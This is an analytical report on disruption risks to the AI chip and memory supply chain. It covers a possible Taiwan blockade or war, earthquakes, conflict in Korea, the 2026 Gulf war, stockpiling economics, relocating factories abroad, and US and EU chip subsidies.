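Data centres outside the region would keep running, so the blockade would slow growth in installed compute. Suppose installed compute stands at 100 units when the blockade begins and would normally reach 330 in a year, the growth rate Epoch AI estimates. If shipments continue for one month and then fall to 5 percent of what was planned, installed compute would reach only about 120 units, or 63 percent below plan. This does not account for accelerators that break down and cannot be replaced.

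Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. As of May 2025, almost three quarters of the world total was in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and all the leading developers together probably used less than half (Epoch AI), so they could keep growing for a while by taking compute from other users.

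The forum post argues that the United States might even keep much of its lead over China. Both countries depend on Taiwan, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. But Chinese chip factories would probably survive, so the balance would shift towards whichever country expanded its own production faster. The author is openly unsure which country that would be.

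### Estimates of the economic loss

A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, according to the most detailed public estimate, which Bloomberg published in February 2026.

| Loss of GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

Bloomberg Economics adds up the effects of lost chips, lost trade and a financial shock. It assumes that industries that use chips lose output in proportion to the lost supply. In its blockade scenario, production of advanced electronics falls by 60 percent and production of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. In its war scenario, these losses rise to 75 and 65 percent outside China. The United States and China impose tariffs of 50 percent on each other in a blockade and stop trading in a war.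 The financial shock is a jump in market volatility similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3 percent of world output. Losing three quarters of that would cost at most 4 percent of world GDP, so more than half of the war estimate comes from knock-on effects, trade and finance.

The chip assumption applies the fixed-proportions rule for a whole year. That is probably too strict for carmakers and appliance makers, which could redesign products or reserve chips for their most valuable models. Bloomberg also assumes for simplicity that each crisis lasts a year, although it expects a blockade to end much sooner. Other choices make the estimate too low. The estimate leaves out the loss of Chinese critical minerals and magnets, and a crash in AI shares could be worse than the model allows. If every industry that depends on chips stopped,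 the world would lose more than 15 percent of GDP.

Other estimates vary widely. A confidential 2022 study for the American chip industry found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 11 percent in the United States and 16 percent in China (Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), citing a New York Times report). Fakti.bg's *Blockade of Taiwan Strait Could Paralyze Global Economy* cites an earlier estimate of more than $2 trillion for a blockade, before counting any international response. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost the European Union about $2 trillion in the first year and shrink Germany's economy by 14 percent (The Public's *A potential war by China over Taiwan would cost the EU*). In September 2026 Raymond Greene, the American representative in Taipei, said a conflict could cost more than the Second World War (Focus Taiwan's *Economic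 impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026)).

### Whether shared losses deter a war

Many Taiwanese believe that their chip industry protects them, an idea known as the silicon shield. In a conflict over the island, China would lose its own supply of Taiwanese chips and much of its trade. Nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the Taiwan Strait, including a third of its imports by value, according to a CSIS study reported in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). The shield is also supposed to give the United States a reason to defend Taiwan, and Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on chips could strengthen that reason.

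Sceptics doubt that economic harm would deter China from invading Taiwan, since Russia invaded Ukraine despite the harm to its own economy. Chinese leaders since Mao have tied the Communist Party's legitimacy to unification, so they may accept a large loss to achieve it. People also dispute whether Taiwan's chips give the US enough reason to defend it. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC's factories can't justify war with a nuclear power.

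Fear of economic loss can also work against Taiwan. Cancian warns that other countries might press it to submit in the hope of restoring normal trade quickly. China could exploit that fear with a blockade that it could tighten or relax.

The absence of a war so far doesn't prove that deterrence works. At the CSIS launch, Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, complained that people credit deterrence whenever an attack doesn't happen, without studying why. Economic loss probably does make a deliberate invasion less attractive, but it offers less protection against a limited blockade that escalates out of control. In two of the five CSIS games in which players could escalate freely, the conflict grew until missiles struck mainland China, Guam and Japan.

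Forecasts of the risk differ. American intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable. Bloomberg rates the probability of war as low and of a blockade as very low, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Freymann thinks coercion short of war is the greater danger. Traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at about 37 percent when the forum post appeared.

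### Earthquakes

Taiwan's earthquakes are a better-documented common cause of disruption, and so far a much milder one. On 3 April 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, the island's strongest in 25 years, struck off the east coast and disrupted both processor production at TSMC and memory production at Micron. TSMC said that more than 70 percent of its machines were working again within ten hours, and it later told investors that its factories had fully recovered by the third day. It scrapped some wafers and estimated the loss at about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance. Micron estimated that the earthquake could reduce its DRAM supply for a quarter by up to a mid-single-digit percentage.

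A magnitude 6.4 earthquake on 21 January 2025 was weaker but did more damage to TSMC, because it struck closer to the company's southern factories. TSMC estimated its loss at NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million). Press estimates of the ruined wafers ranged from about 10,000 to over 30,000. Even the highest estimate is less than 1 percent of the 4.5 million wafers TSMC now ships in a quarter, although many of the lost wafers were probably advanced ones. TSMC kept its revenue forecast for the quarter but expected to finish near the lower end of the range.

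Both recoveries were quick because the buildings stayed standing and power, ports and engineers were available. A stronger earthquake directly under a chip district could take away several of these at once. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, the chipmaker Renesas needed nearly three months to restart its main damaged factory, even with up to 2,500 people a day helping, many of them from carmakers. If several factories were damaged that badly at the same time, they would compete for the same specialists.

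### War or disaster in South Korea

Memory production is concentrated in South Korea roughly as processor production is in Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix have 83 percent of the HBM market, and much of their production is in the region around Seoul, not far from North Korea. In the example with 100 units of installed compute and 8 more added each month, losing 83 percent of the HBM supply for six months would leave about 116 units at the end instead of 148, even with a month's stock of HBM.

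Converting ordinary memory lines would help little, because the same two companies also make 67 percent of the world's DRAM and Micron would be the only large supplier left.

In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a full-scale war in Korea would cost the world about $4 trillion, or 3.9 percent of GDP, in the first year. That is well under half its estimate for a war over Taiwan, but the difference would be smaller for AI hardware, because losing either country's supplies would stop production of most accelerators. An earthquake is less likely to disrupt South Korean supplies, because the strongest recorded there with modern instruments had a magnitude of only 5.8.

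A war over Taiwan would also disrupt South Korea. In Bloomberg's scenario, the war disrupts Korean ports and cuts the country's GDP by 23 percent, with chips accounting for 15.5 points of that. The war would also stop Micron's factories in Taiwan, so all three HBM suppliers could be disrupted at the same time.

### What the Gulf war does and does not show

The Gulf war of 2026 hit several inputs at once, cutting off natural gas and helium and damaging data centres within days, but chip production continued. In March, Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* warned that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz was days away from crippling Taiwan's chip industry. A month later, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) judged that outcome unlikely, and its reasoning has held up well. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in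 2024, less than 3 percent of its revenue, so power prices would have had to rise more than tenfold to threaten its factories.

This is good evidence that chipmakers can get through a partial shortage of several inputs at once by paying more for them. The war left most of the world's LNG and helium on the market, and ships could still bring them to Taiwan. It also struck a region that Epoch AI never expected to host more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centres. Epoch AI thought the loss of Gulf investment might matter more, but estimated it at only tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with total AI spending that could soon exceed $1 trillion.

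In May, the Taipei Times (2026) called the halt in Qatari gas supplies a realistic preview of a Chinese blockade, but a blockade would also stop the ships that brought replacement supplies.

Because of the response to the war, a severe disruption of American exports would now cut supplies of both gas and helium to Taiwan and South Korea.

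## What stockpiles, second suppliers and new factories protect against

A stock of helium can replace a missed delivery the next day, while a new chip factory takes years to build but can produce chips for decades. The table compares the main kinds of protection by what they cover, how soon they work and what they cost.

| Measure | Disruption it covers | Time until it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
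| Stocks of gases, fuel and parts | Interrupted deliveries | None | Storage |
| Stock of finished accelerators | Any halt in production | None | Rapid loss of value |
| Second supplier | Failure of one company | Weeks if already approved, otherwise months or years | Redesign and testing |
| Long contract | Being outbid in a shortage | From the date it begins | Advance payment |
| Factory in another region | War or disaster in the first region | Three years or more | Higher production costs |

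### What companies can store

The cost of a stockpile depends mostly on how quickly its contents lose value. Helium keeps for years in a salt cavern but only for weeks in a shipping container. A factory that holds 90 days' supply and uses its oldest helium first stores each delivery for 90 days, so it needs refrigerated tanks.

The helium itself is cheap. Three months' supply for the world's chip industry would cost $115 million to $143 million at the pre-war price. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) cites a forecast of $1.51 trillion for world chip sales in 2026, or about $170 million an hour. Even if storing the helium for a year cost as much as buying it, the storage would cost less than the industry's sales in one hour.

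Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is more expensive to hold because a country needs so much of it. Taiwan uses about 65,000 tonnes a day, nearly a full cargo. Each extra day of reserves therefore requires about $95 million of gas at the December price, plus the tanks to store it.

Spare parts keep for years but fit only certain machines, and a factory also needs engineers who can install them. Memory keeps well too, but its price can fall while it is in storage, and new accelerators need new types. For example, Nvidia's Rubin accelerators use HBM4, so a company building them can't use a stockpile of HBM3E.

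### Three months of accelerators

Finished accelerators would cover the widest range of disruptions, from a fire at a memory factory to a blockade of Taiwan, but they lose value quickly. If performance per dollar improves by a fraction g each year and money costs r a year, then holding an accelerator for t years before installing it costs

cost = 1 − 1/(1 + g)^t + rt

as a fraction of its price. The first part is the saving the buyer would have made by waiting for better hardware, and the last term is interest. With a three-month wait and interest at 10 percent a year, the results are:

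| Yearly improvement in performance per dollar | Loss of value in three months | Total cost with interest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| 40% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| 60% | 11.1% | 13.6% |

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of accelerators a quarter and always keeps the latest quarter's purchases in reserve. If accelerators improve 40 percent a year, the reserve costs about $4.2 billion a year. If a serious disruption has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the reserve would have to prevent about $85 billion in losses when one occurs, or 8.5 times its purchase price, to pay for itself.

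The cost is higher during a shortage, because the company can't buy extra accelerators and has to leave some of its deliveries uninstalled. If every buyer did this while installed compute was growing 3.3-fold a year, the world would always be three months behind, with 26 percent fewer accelerators running than it could have had. That is a bigger loss than in the earlier example, where halving the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for six months left installed compute 17 percent below plan.

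Installing accelerators immediately makes more sense than leaving them idle in reserve. The company can give some of them work that can wait, such as research, and move them to urgent work in an emergency. This protects the most valuable services, though it doesn't replace lost production.

TSMC also discourages its customers from stockpiling. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that the company checks the progress of AI data centres, down to their racks, to make sure its chips don't end up in inventory (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC has good reason to check, because when supply is short, one company's reserve leaves less for the others. Wei also said that adding up all the customers' demand figures doesn't give a true total, because each customer is so optimistic about its own growth.

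### Taiwan's call for public reserves

On 8 April 2026, during the Gulf war, the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association asked the government to build reserves of helium and liquefied natural gas. Its chair, Cliff Hou, also a senior vice president of TSMC, wanted Taiwan to hold larger stocks, as Japan and the United States do. TVBS News reports that the association's executive director, Wu Chih-yi, proposed a helium reserve modelled on strategic oil reserves. Taiwan had no public stock of helium at the time.

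The association also supported restarting nuclear power plants, the first time Taiwan's chip industry had done so, according to VnEconomy. Hou said members could manage on existing stocks in the short term but was concerned about the longer term. Simorre (2026), in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, expected the helium problem to strengthen the case for treating industrial supplies as part of Taiwan's energy security.

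The case for a public LNG reserve is strong because the whole island depends on the same power stations. The case for a public helium reserve is weaker because TSMC could easily pay for its own. The company kept 67.7 percent of its second-quarter revenue after production costs and held $110 billion in cash and securities. A public helium reserve would be easier to justify if it also served hospitals and laboratories, which had much more trouble getting helium this year than chipmakers did.

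In a complete blockade, 90 days of helium would be of little use to a factory once Taiwan's 11-day natural gas reserve ran out and its electricity began to fail. Taiwan would therefore gain more from extra fuel storage or nuclear power than from a very large helium reserve.

### Second suppliers and long contracts

A second supplier protects a buyer only if it has spare capacity and the buyer has already approved its product. For HBM, approval and the first deliveries can take many months. Changing the company that makes a processor takes much longer. Wei of TSMC says it takes about five years to learn a new manufacturing technology, try it on test chips, prepare capacity and reach high volume. TSMC benefits if customers believe this, and the estimate is for a new partnership. A designer that already works with Samsung or Intel could move a product sooner.

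Keeping two suppliers for the same processor is expensive even when nothing goes wrong. The designer has to adapt the circuits to each factory's process, buy two sets of masks and test both versions, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for an advanced chip. A company that sells tens of billions of dollars of accelerators a year can afford that, but a start-up with one product usually can't.

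TSMC welcomes competition in packaging, where its shortage of capacity is limiting its customers' growth. Wei told investors that Intel's packaging could help TSMC sell more processor wafers. In June, TSMC also signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). The shortage may therefore do more to create second suppliers of packaging than concern about war has.

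A long contract gives a buyer a claim on future output, which protects it from being outbid but not from a factory closure. Prepaying can help the supplier build the capacity to meet that claim. If a buyer whose cost of capital is 10 percent a year pays $1 billion two years before delivery, paying early costs it $210 million. Micron has gone further to secure helium. TechInsights reports that Air Liquide, Micron's long-term partner, is building a plant in Idaho to supply it. A nearby source also avoids shipping by sea, the part of the helium supply chain that failed in 2026.

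### Why companies buy too little protection

Suppose a supplier could avoid a shutdown by spending $30 million a year on stockpiles and spare equipment. The shutdown has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and would cost the supplier $1 billion. Its customers would lose another $2.4 billion, based on the ratio of customers' to suppliers' lost sales that Barrot and Sauvagnat found after natural disasters. The protection would save the supplier an average of $20 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the supplier doesn't buy it. If customers' losses are included, the average saving is $68 million a year, more than twice the cost.

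Economists call the customers' losses an externality, because the supplier deciding how much stock to hold doesn't bear them. Customers can correct this by paying the supplier to hold more. Such a deal is easier in AI hardware, which has a few very large buyers, than in an industry with thousands of small ones. But these large buyers have little reason to count the losses of the hospitals, researchers and small companies that rent their computers.

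A company that holds stock can also profit from high prices in a shortage, but it has less reason to hold stock if its contracts cap prices or it expects the government to step in. It may also expect a public rescue if a disaster hits all its competitors at once. These are reasons for some public support, but they don't determine how much a government should spend or whether it should spend the money on factories.

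### Factories under construction

The table shows when the main new plants should start making chips in volume.

| Plant | Product | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4-nanometre processors | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre processors | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2-nanometre and later processors | By 2030 |
| TSMC Japan, second fab | 3-nanometre processors | 2028 |
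| Micron Idaho, first new fab | DRAM | After first wafers in 2027 |
| Micron Hiroshima, Japan | HBM | About 2028 |
| SK Hynix Indiana | HBM stacks | Second half of 2028 |
| South Korea's southwestern cluster | Memory | Probably the 2030s |

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, started building in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024. The first fab now contributes to profits (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). Construction of the second has gone faster than planned. In January TSMC moved its start of production from 2028 to the second half of 2027 after American customers asked for more capacity sooner (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). The third fab should receive its first equipment in September 2027. If it then took as long as the second to start production, it would be ready in mid-2028, but TSMC promises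 production only by the end of the decade.

On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab. The full plan costs $265 billion and includes ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* says this total already includes the extra $100 billion announced in July, which some news reports from the ceremony counted twice.

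Apple expects the site to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, and AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors made there. These numbers can't be compared with accelerator shipments, because a phone chip is much smaller, so a wafer yields many more of them.

Wafers made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, as Mint's *‘No more wafers’* confirmed in December. In July Taiwan's government approved TSMC's $20 billion investment in an Arizona wafer fab and packaging plant (Han, 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). Amkor has been planning to start production at its own Arizona plant in early 2028. Both companies will then need to install enough machines and qualify each product, so Arizona probably won't have a useful amount of packaging for large accelerators before 2028 or 2029.

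SK Hynix's $3.9 billion plant in Indiana will stack and package HBM, but the memory dies will come from South Korea. The plant would help if a fire or equipment failure stopped stacking in South Korea, but it would soon run out of dies if the memory factories there stopped.

Micron is building complete memory factories in Idaho and New York, and it plans to package HBM in the United States too. Production in New York should begin around 2030. Micron's new HBM plant in Hiroshima, supported by up to 500 billion yen (more than $3 billion) in Japanese subsidies, adds production outside Taiwan and South Korea. Japan also has earthquakes, and because it imports its fuel by sea, Micron's American factories would add more protection than the Hiroshima plant against a wider conflict in East Asia.

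In South Korea's largest new project, Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won (about $600 billion) on four memory fabs in the southwest of the country, 박 reports. The government will provide power and water and intends to prepare the site within five years. A member of parliament thinks the cluster could grow to nine fabs. The new cluster would be further from North Korea than the factories near Seoul and would spread out electricity demand, but a national fuel shortage could still stop production at both clusters.

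### What American subsidies and tariffs achieved

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the American chip industry. TSMC's award was up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for its first three Arizona fabs. SK Hynix's was up to $458 million in grants, and Micron's was about $6.4 billion. A separate tax credit can be worth more. In 2025, Congress raised it from 25 to 35 percent of eligible investment, so a company that spends $20 billion on an eligible fab can save $7 billion in tax. The credit only covers projects that begin construction by the end of 2026.

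President Trump has relied more on tariffs and government ownership. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised the company. At the December ceremony in Arizona, Trump said tariffs reward companies for building in the United States because companies pay no tariffs on products they make there (Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*). Under a January 2026 agreement with Taiwan, companies building American fabs can import chips tariff-free up to a limit based on the capacity they are adding.

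It is hard to tell which policy worked, because TSMC's plan grew for several reasons. The plan started at $12 billion in 2020, before the CHIPS Act, and had reached $65 billion when TSMC received its CHIPS Act award. It rose to $165 billion in March 2025 under the threat of tariffs, then to $265 billion in July 2026, when TSMC cited strong demand from its American customers. The $6.6 billion grant is 2.5 percent of the current total, so it can't explain most of the growth, but it may have helped bring about the first fabs, which made later ones easier to build. State tax relief also still matters. TSMC has told Texas officials that whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab there depends on tax relief, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*.

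The effect on American dependence has been small so far. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in December that less than 2 percent of the cutting-edge chips used in the United States were made there. The government aims to raise that share to 40 percent and then 50 percent.

### Europe's second attempt

The European Union set out in 2023 to raise its share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030. Alliancy's *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne* reports that the share rose from 8.9 percent in 2021 to 10.5 percent in 2025, or 0.4 points a year. The share would now have to rise by 1.9 points a year to meet the target. The EU's auditors expect it to reach only 11.7 percent.

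The first Chips Act attracted investment. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) counts more than €52 billion in public and private commitments to factories now under way. But Intel abandoned large plants in Germany and Poland. Intel was in financial trouble at the time, so this is weak evidence against subsidies in general, though the withdrawal does show the risk of relying on one large project. Approval could also be slow. The Italian start-up Ephos waited two years for a €41.5 million grant, according to InfoCom's *Η Ε.Ε. ετοιμάζει νέο πλαίσιο για τη βιομηχανία των chips* (2026).

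The Commission proposed a revised act in June 2026, which the European Parliament and member states still have to negotiate. Income Magazine's *UE estimează că are nevoie de 120 de miliarde de euro* cites a Bloomberg report that the plan would need about €120 billion of public and private money by 2035. One project under study is a €30 billion plant for AI chips and other advanced processors. Pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033, so the plant would offer no protection for the rest of this decade.

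The proposal's emergency powers could work sooner. Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026) explains that the Commission would first need evidence of a serious shortage affecting critical sectors, and the member states would then vote on whether to declare a crisis. If they declared one, the Commission could demand information from chip companies, buy chips on behalf of several countries and require some factories to serve critical customers first. A large company that ignored a priority order could pay up to 1.5 percent of its daily turnover for each working day, or about €41,000 a day for a company with €1 billion in annual turnover.

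Priority orders would apply only to companies that had special status under the act or had accepted the duty in return for public money. They could move ordinary chips from one European customer to another, but Europe makes almost none of the advanced processors that AI needs, and the Commission can't give orders to a factory in Taiwan. Joint purchasing might help governments get a better price or stop them from bidding against one another, but it wouldn't increase the world's supply.

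Mondaq describes another part of the proposal, a power to label some sectors as prone to risk and require them to hold stocks or use two suppliers. This could build up stocks before a crisis and would address the problem of companies buying too little protection. But if many sectors began stockpiling during the present shortage, they would make it worse.

### Earlier warnings

Governments also want better information about supply chains. In 2025 a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia led China to block exports of the company's chips, and European carmakers ran short before officials clearly knew who depended on those chips. The revised EU act would create a platform for companies to share supply data. Factories with special status under the act would have to join, but participation would be voluntary for other companies.

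In *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) tried to automate part of this work. They used a language model to find risks and opportunities in public documents from five companies, including Intel and the gas supplier Air Liquide. The system produced 76,207 items, and an independent check found 92.6 percent of them valid. Its ranking of risks agreed moderately with experts' rankings, with a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

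The system ranked trade restrictions as the main risk across the companies, partly because its method gives geopolitical risks a higher weight. Annual reports can reveal a dependence on one supplier, but they are also too slow to give warning of a fire or a strike next week. Data on stocks and deliveries would be more useful for that, but companies are reluctant to share it with competitors.

### Whether duplicate factories waste money

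TSMC expects its factories outside Taiwan to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. If quarterly revenue stayed at the second quarter's $40.2 billion, that would reduce gross profit by about $3.2 billion to $6.4 billion a year.

That extra cost is large for a company but small compared with the possible loss. Bloomberg estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year. If such a war had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the average loss would be $106 billion a year, and the foreign factories would justify their extra cost if they reduced that loss by 3 to 6 percent. They might manage that once they can package their own chips. The factories also produce chips in the meantime, and customers buy everything they make during a shortage.

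This is a reason to build some capacity abroad, but each further factory adds less protection than the last. It also does little to settle whether taxpayers should pay. TSMC's customers can afford to help pay through higher prices, and Wei says they have been asking for more American production.

### New plants with old dependencies

A new factory can share the weaknesses of the old one. TSMC's fabs in Arizona use the same ASML machines as its fabs in Taiwan, and they still rely on the company's Taiwanese engineers and research. Building a fab abroad also doesn't move Taiwan's network of more than 300 chip companies, whose work ranges from design to testing. The Stimson Center argues that being so close together has helped these companies develop better manufacturing methods.

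Relocation still removes dangers specific to a place, such as an earthquake or a blockade. To gain that protection, governments need to support the production step with the least capacity outside that place. Suppose plants outside Taiwan could make 20 percent of the world's accelerator processors but package only 5 percent. If production in Taiwan stopped, those plants could finish only 5 percent of the world's accelerators. Doubling their packaging capacity would double that output, but adding another processor fab would not increase it.

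Packaging is also cheaper to expand. TSMC is spending 70 to 80 percent of its 2026 investment budget of $60 billion to $64 billion on advanced processor technology, and only 10 to 20 percent on packaging, testing, masks and other items combined. European Parliament Research faults the first EU act for a similar choice, concentrating on very large factories and paying too little attention to packaging, materials and design.

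### The risk of a glut

Subsidised factories take years to build and may all open just as demand weakens, creating the overcapacity Howell warns of. Wei expects strong demand until about 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure whether it will dip before then.

Excess capacity would hurt chipmakers by lowering prices, but it would make disruptions less harmful, at least for a while, because stocks would grow and factories would have room to replace a rival's lost output. A long glut, however, can drive suppliers out of business. The German memory maker Qimonda failed in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012 after prices collapsed, and Micron bought Elpida, including its Hiroshima factory. These failures are part of the reason only three large DRAM makers remain outside China.

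A government that wants lasting protection could therefore pay companies to keep some equipment ready for emergencies, as electricity markets pay power stations to be available. That would cost money every year but bring little visible benefit in years without an emergency, so it is harder to defend politically than a new factory.

### National self-sufficiency

A country that makes all of a product at home can still have a single point of failure. The United States made nearly all of its own infant formula in 2022, yet the closure of one plant in Michigan caused a national shortage, which imports helped to relieve. Domestic chipmaking would carry the same risk if one company or region made most of the chips.

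It would also leave the earliest steps exposed. The Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry* found 30 raw materials and other early inputs for which the United States gets at least half of its imports from one country, but no finished products for which this was true. Imports of early inputs were 40 percent more volatile than those of intermediate parts and finished devices. The Wilson Center recommends investing in partner countries and making trade agreements, as well as building at home.

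*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views from a two-day workshop of experts in Europe. The participants thought protectionism would worsen the industry's environmental damage, and they proposed combining local production with international cooperation. They made useful arguments but didn't measure what either approach would cost.

Supporters of domestic production reply that partners may keep scarce goods for themselves in a crisis, as China and Russia did with helium in 2026. Allies can reduce this danger by agreeing in advance how to share. Three countries that share a reserve large enough for two pay a third less than they would for three separate reserves, and they run short only if all three need it at once. This is far more likely if one event can hit them all, as with suppliers in the same region.

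Few agreements oblige countries to share supplies in an emergency. In December 2025 the United States, Japan, South Korea and other countries signed the Pax Silica declaration on cooperation in AI supply chains, but it doesn't require them to share chips or materials. In 2026 Taiwan's gas importer made a more practical arrangement, for mutual assistance with Japanese and South Korean buyers. But all three import their gas by sea through the same part of Asia, so a conflict there could leave none of them with any to spare.
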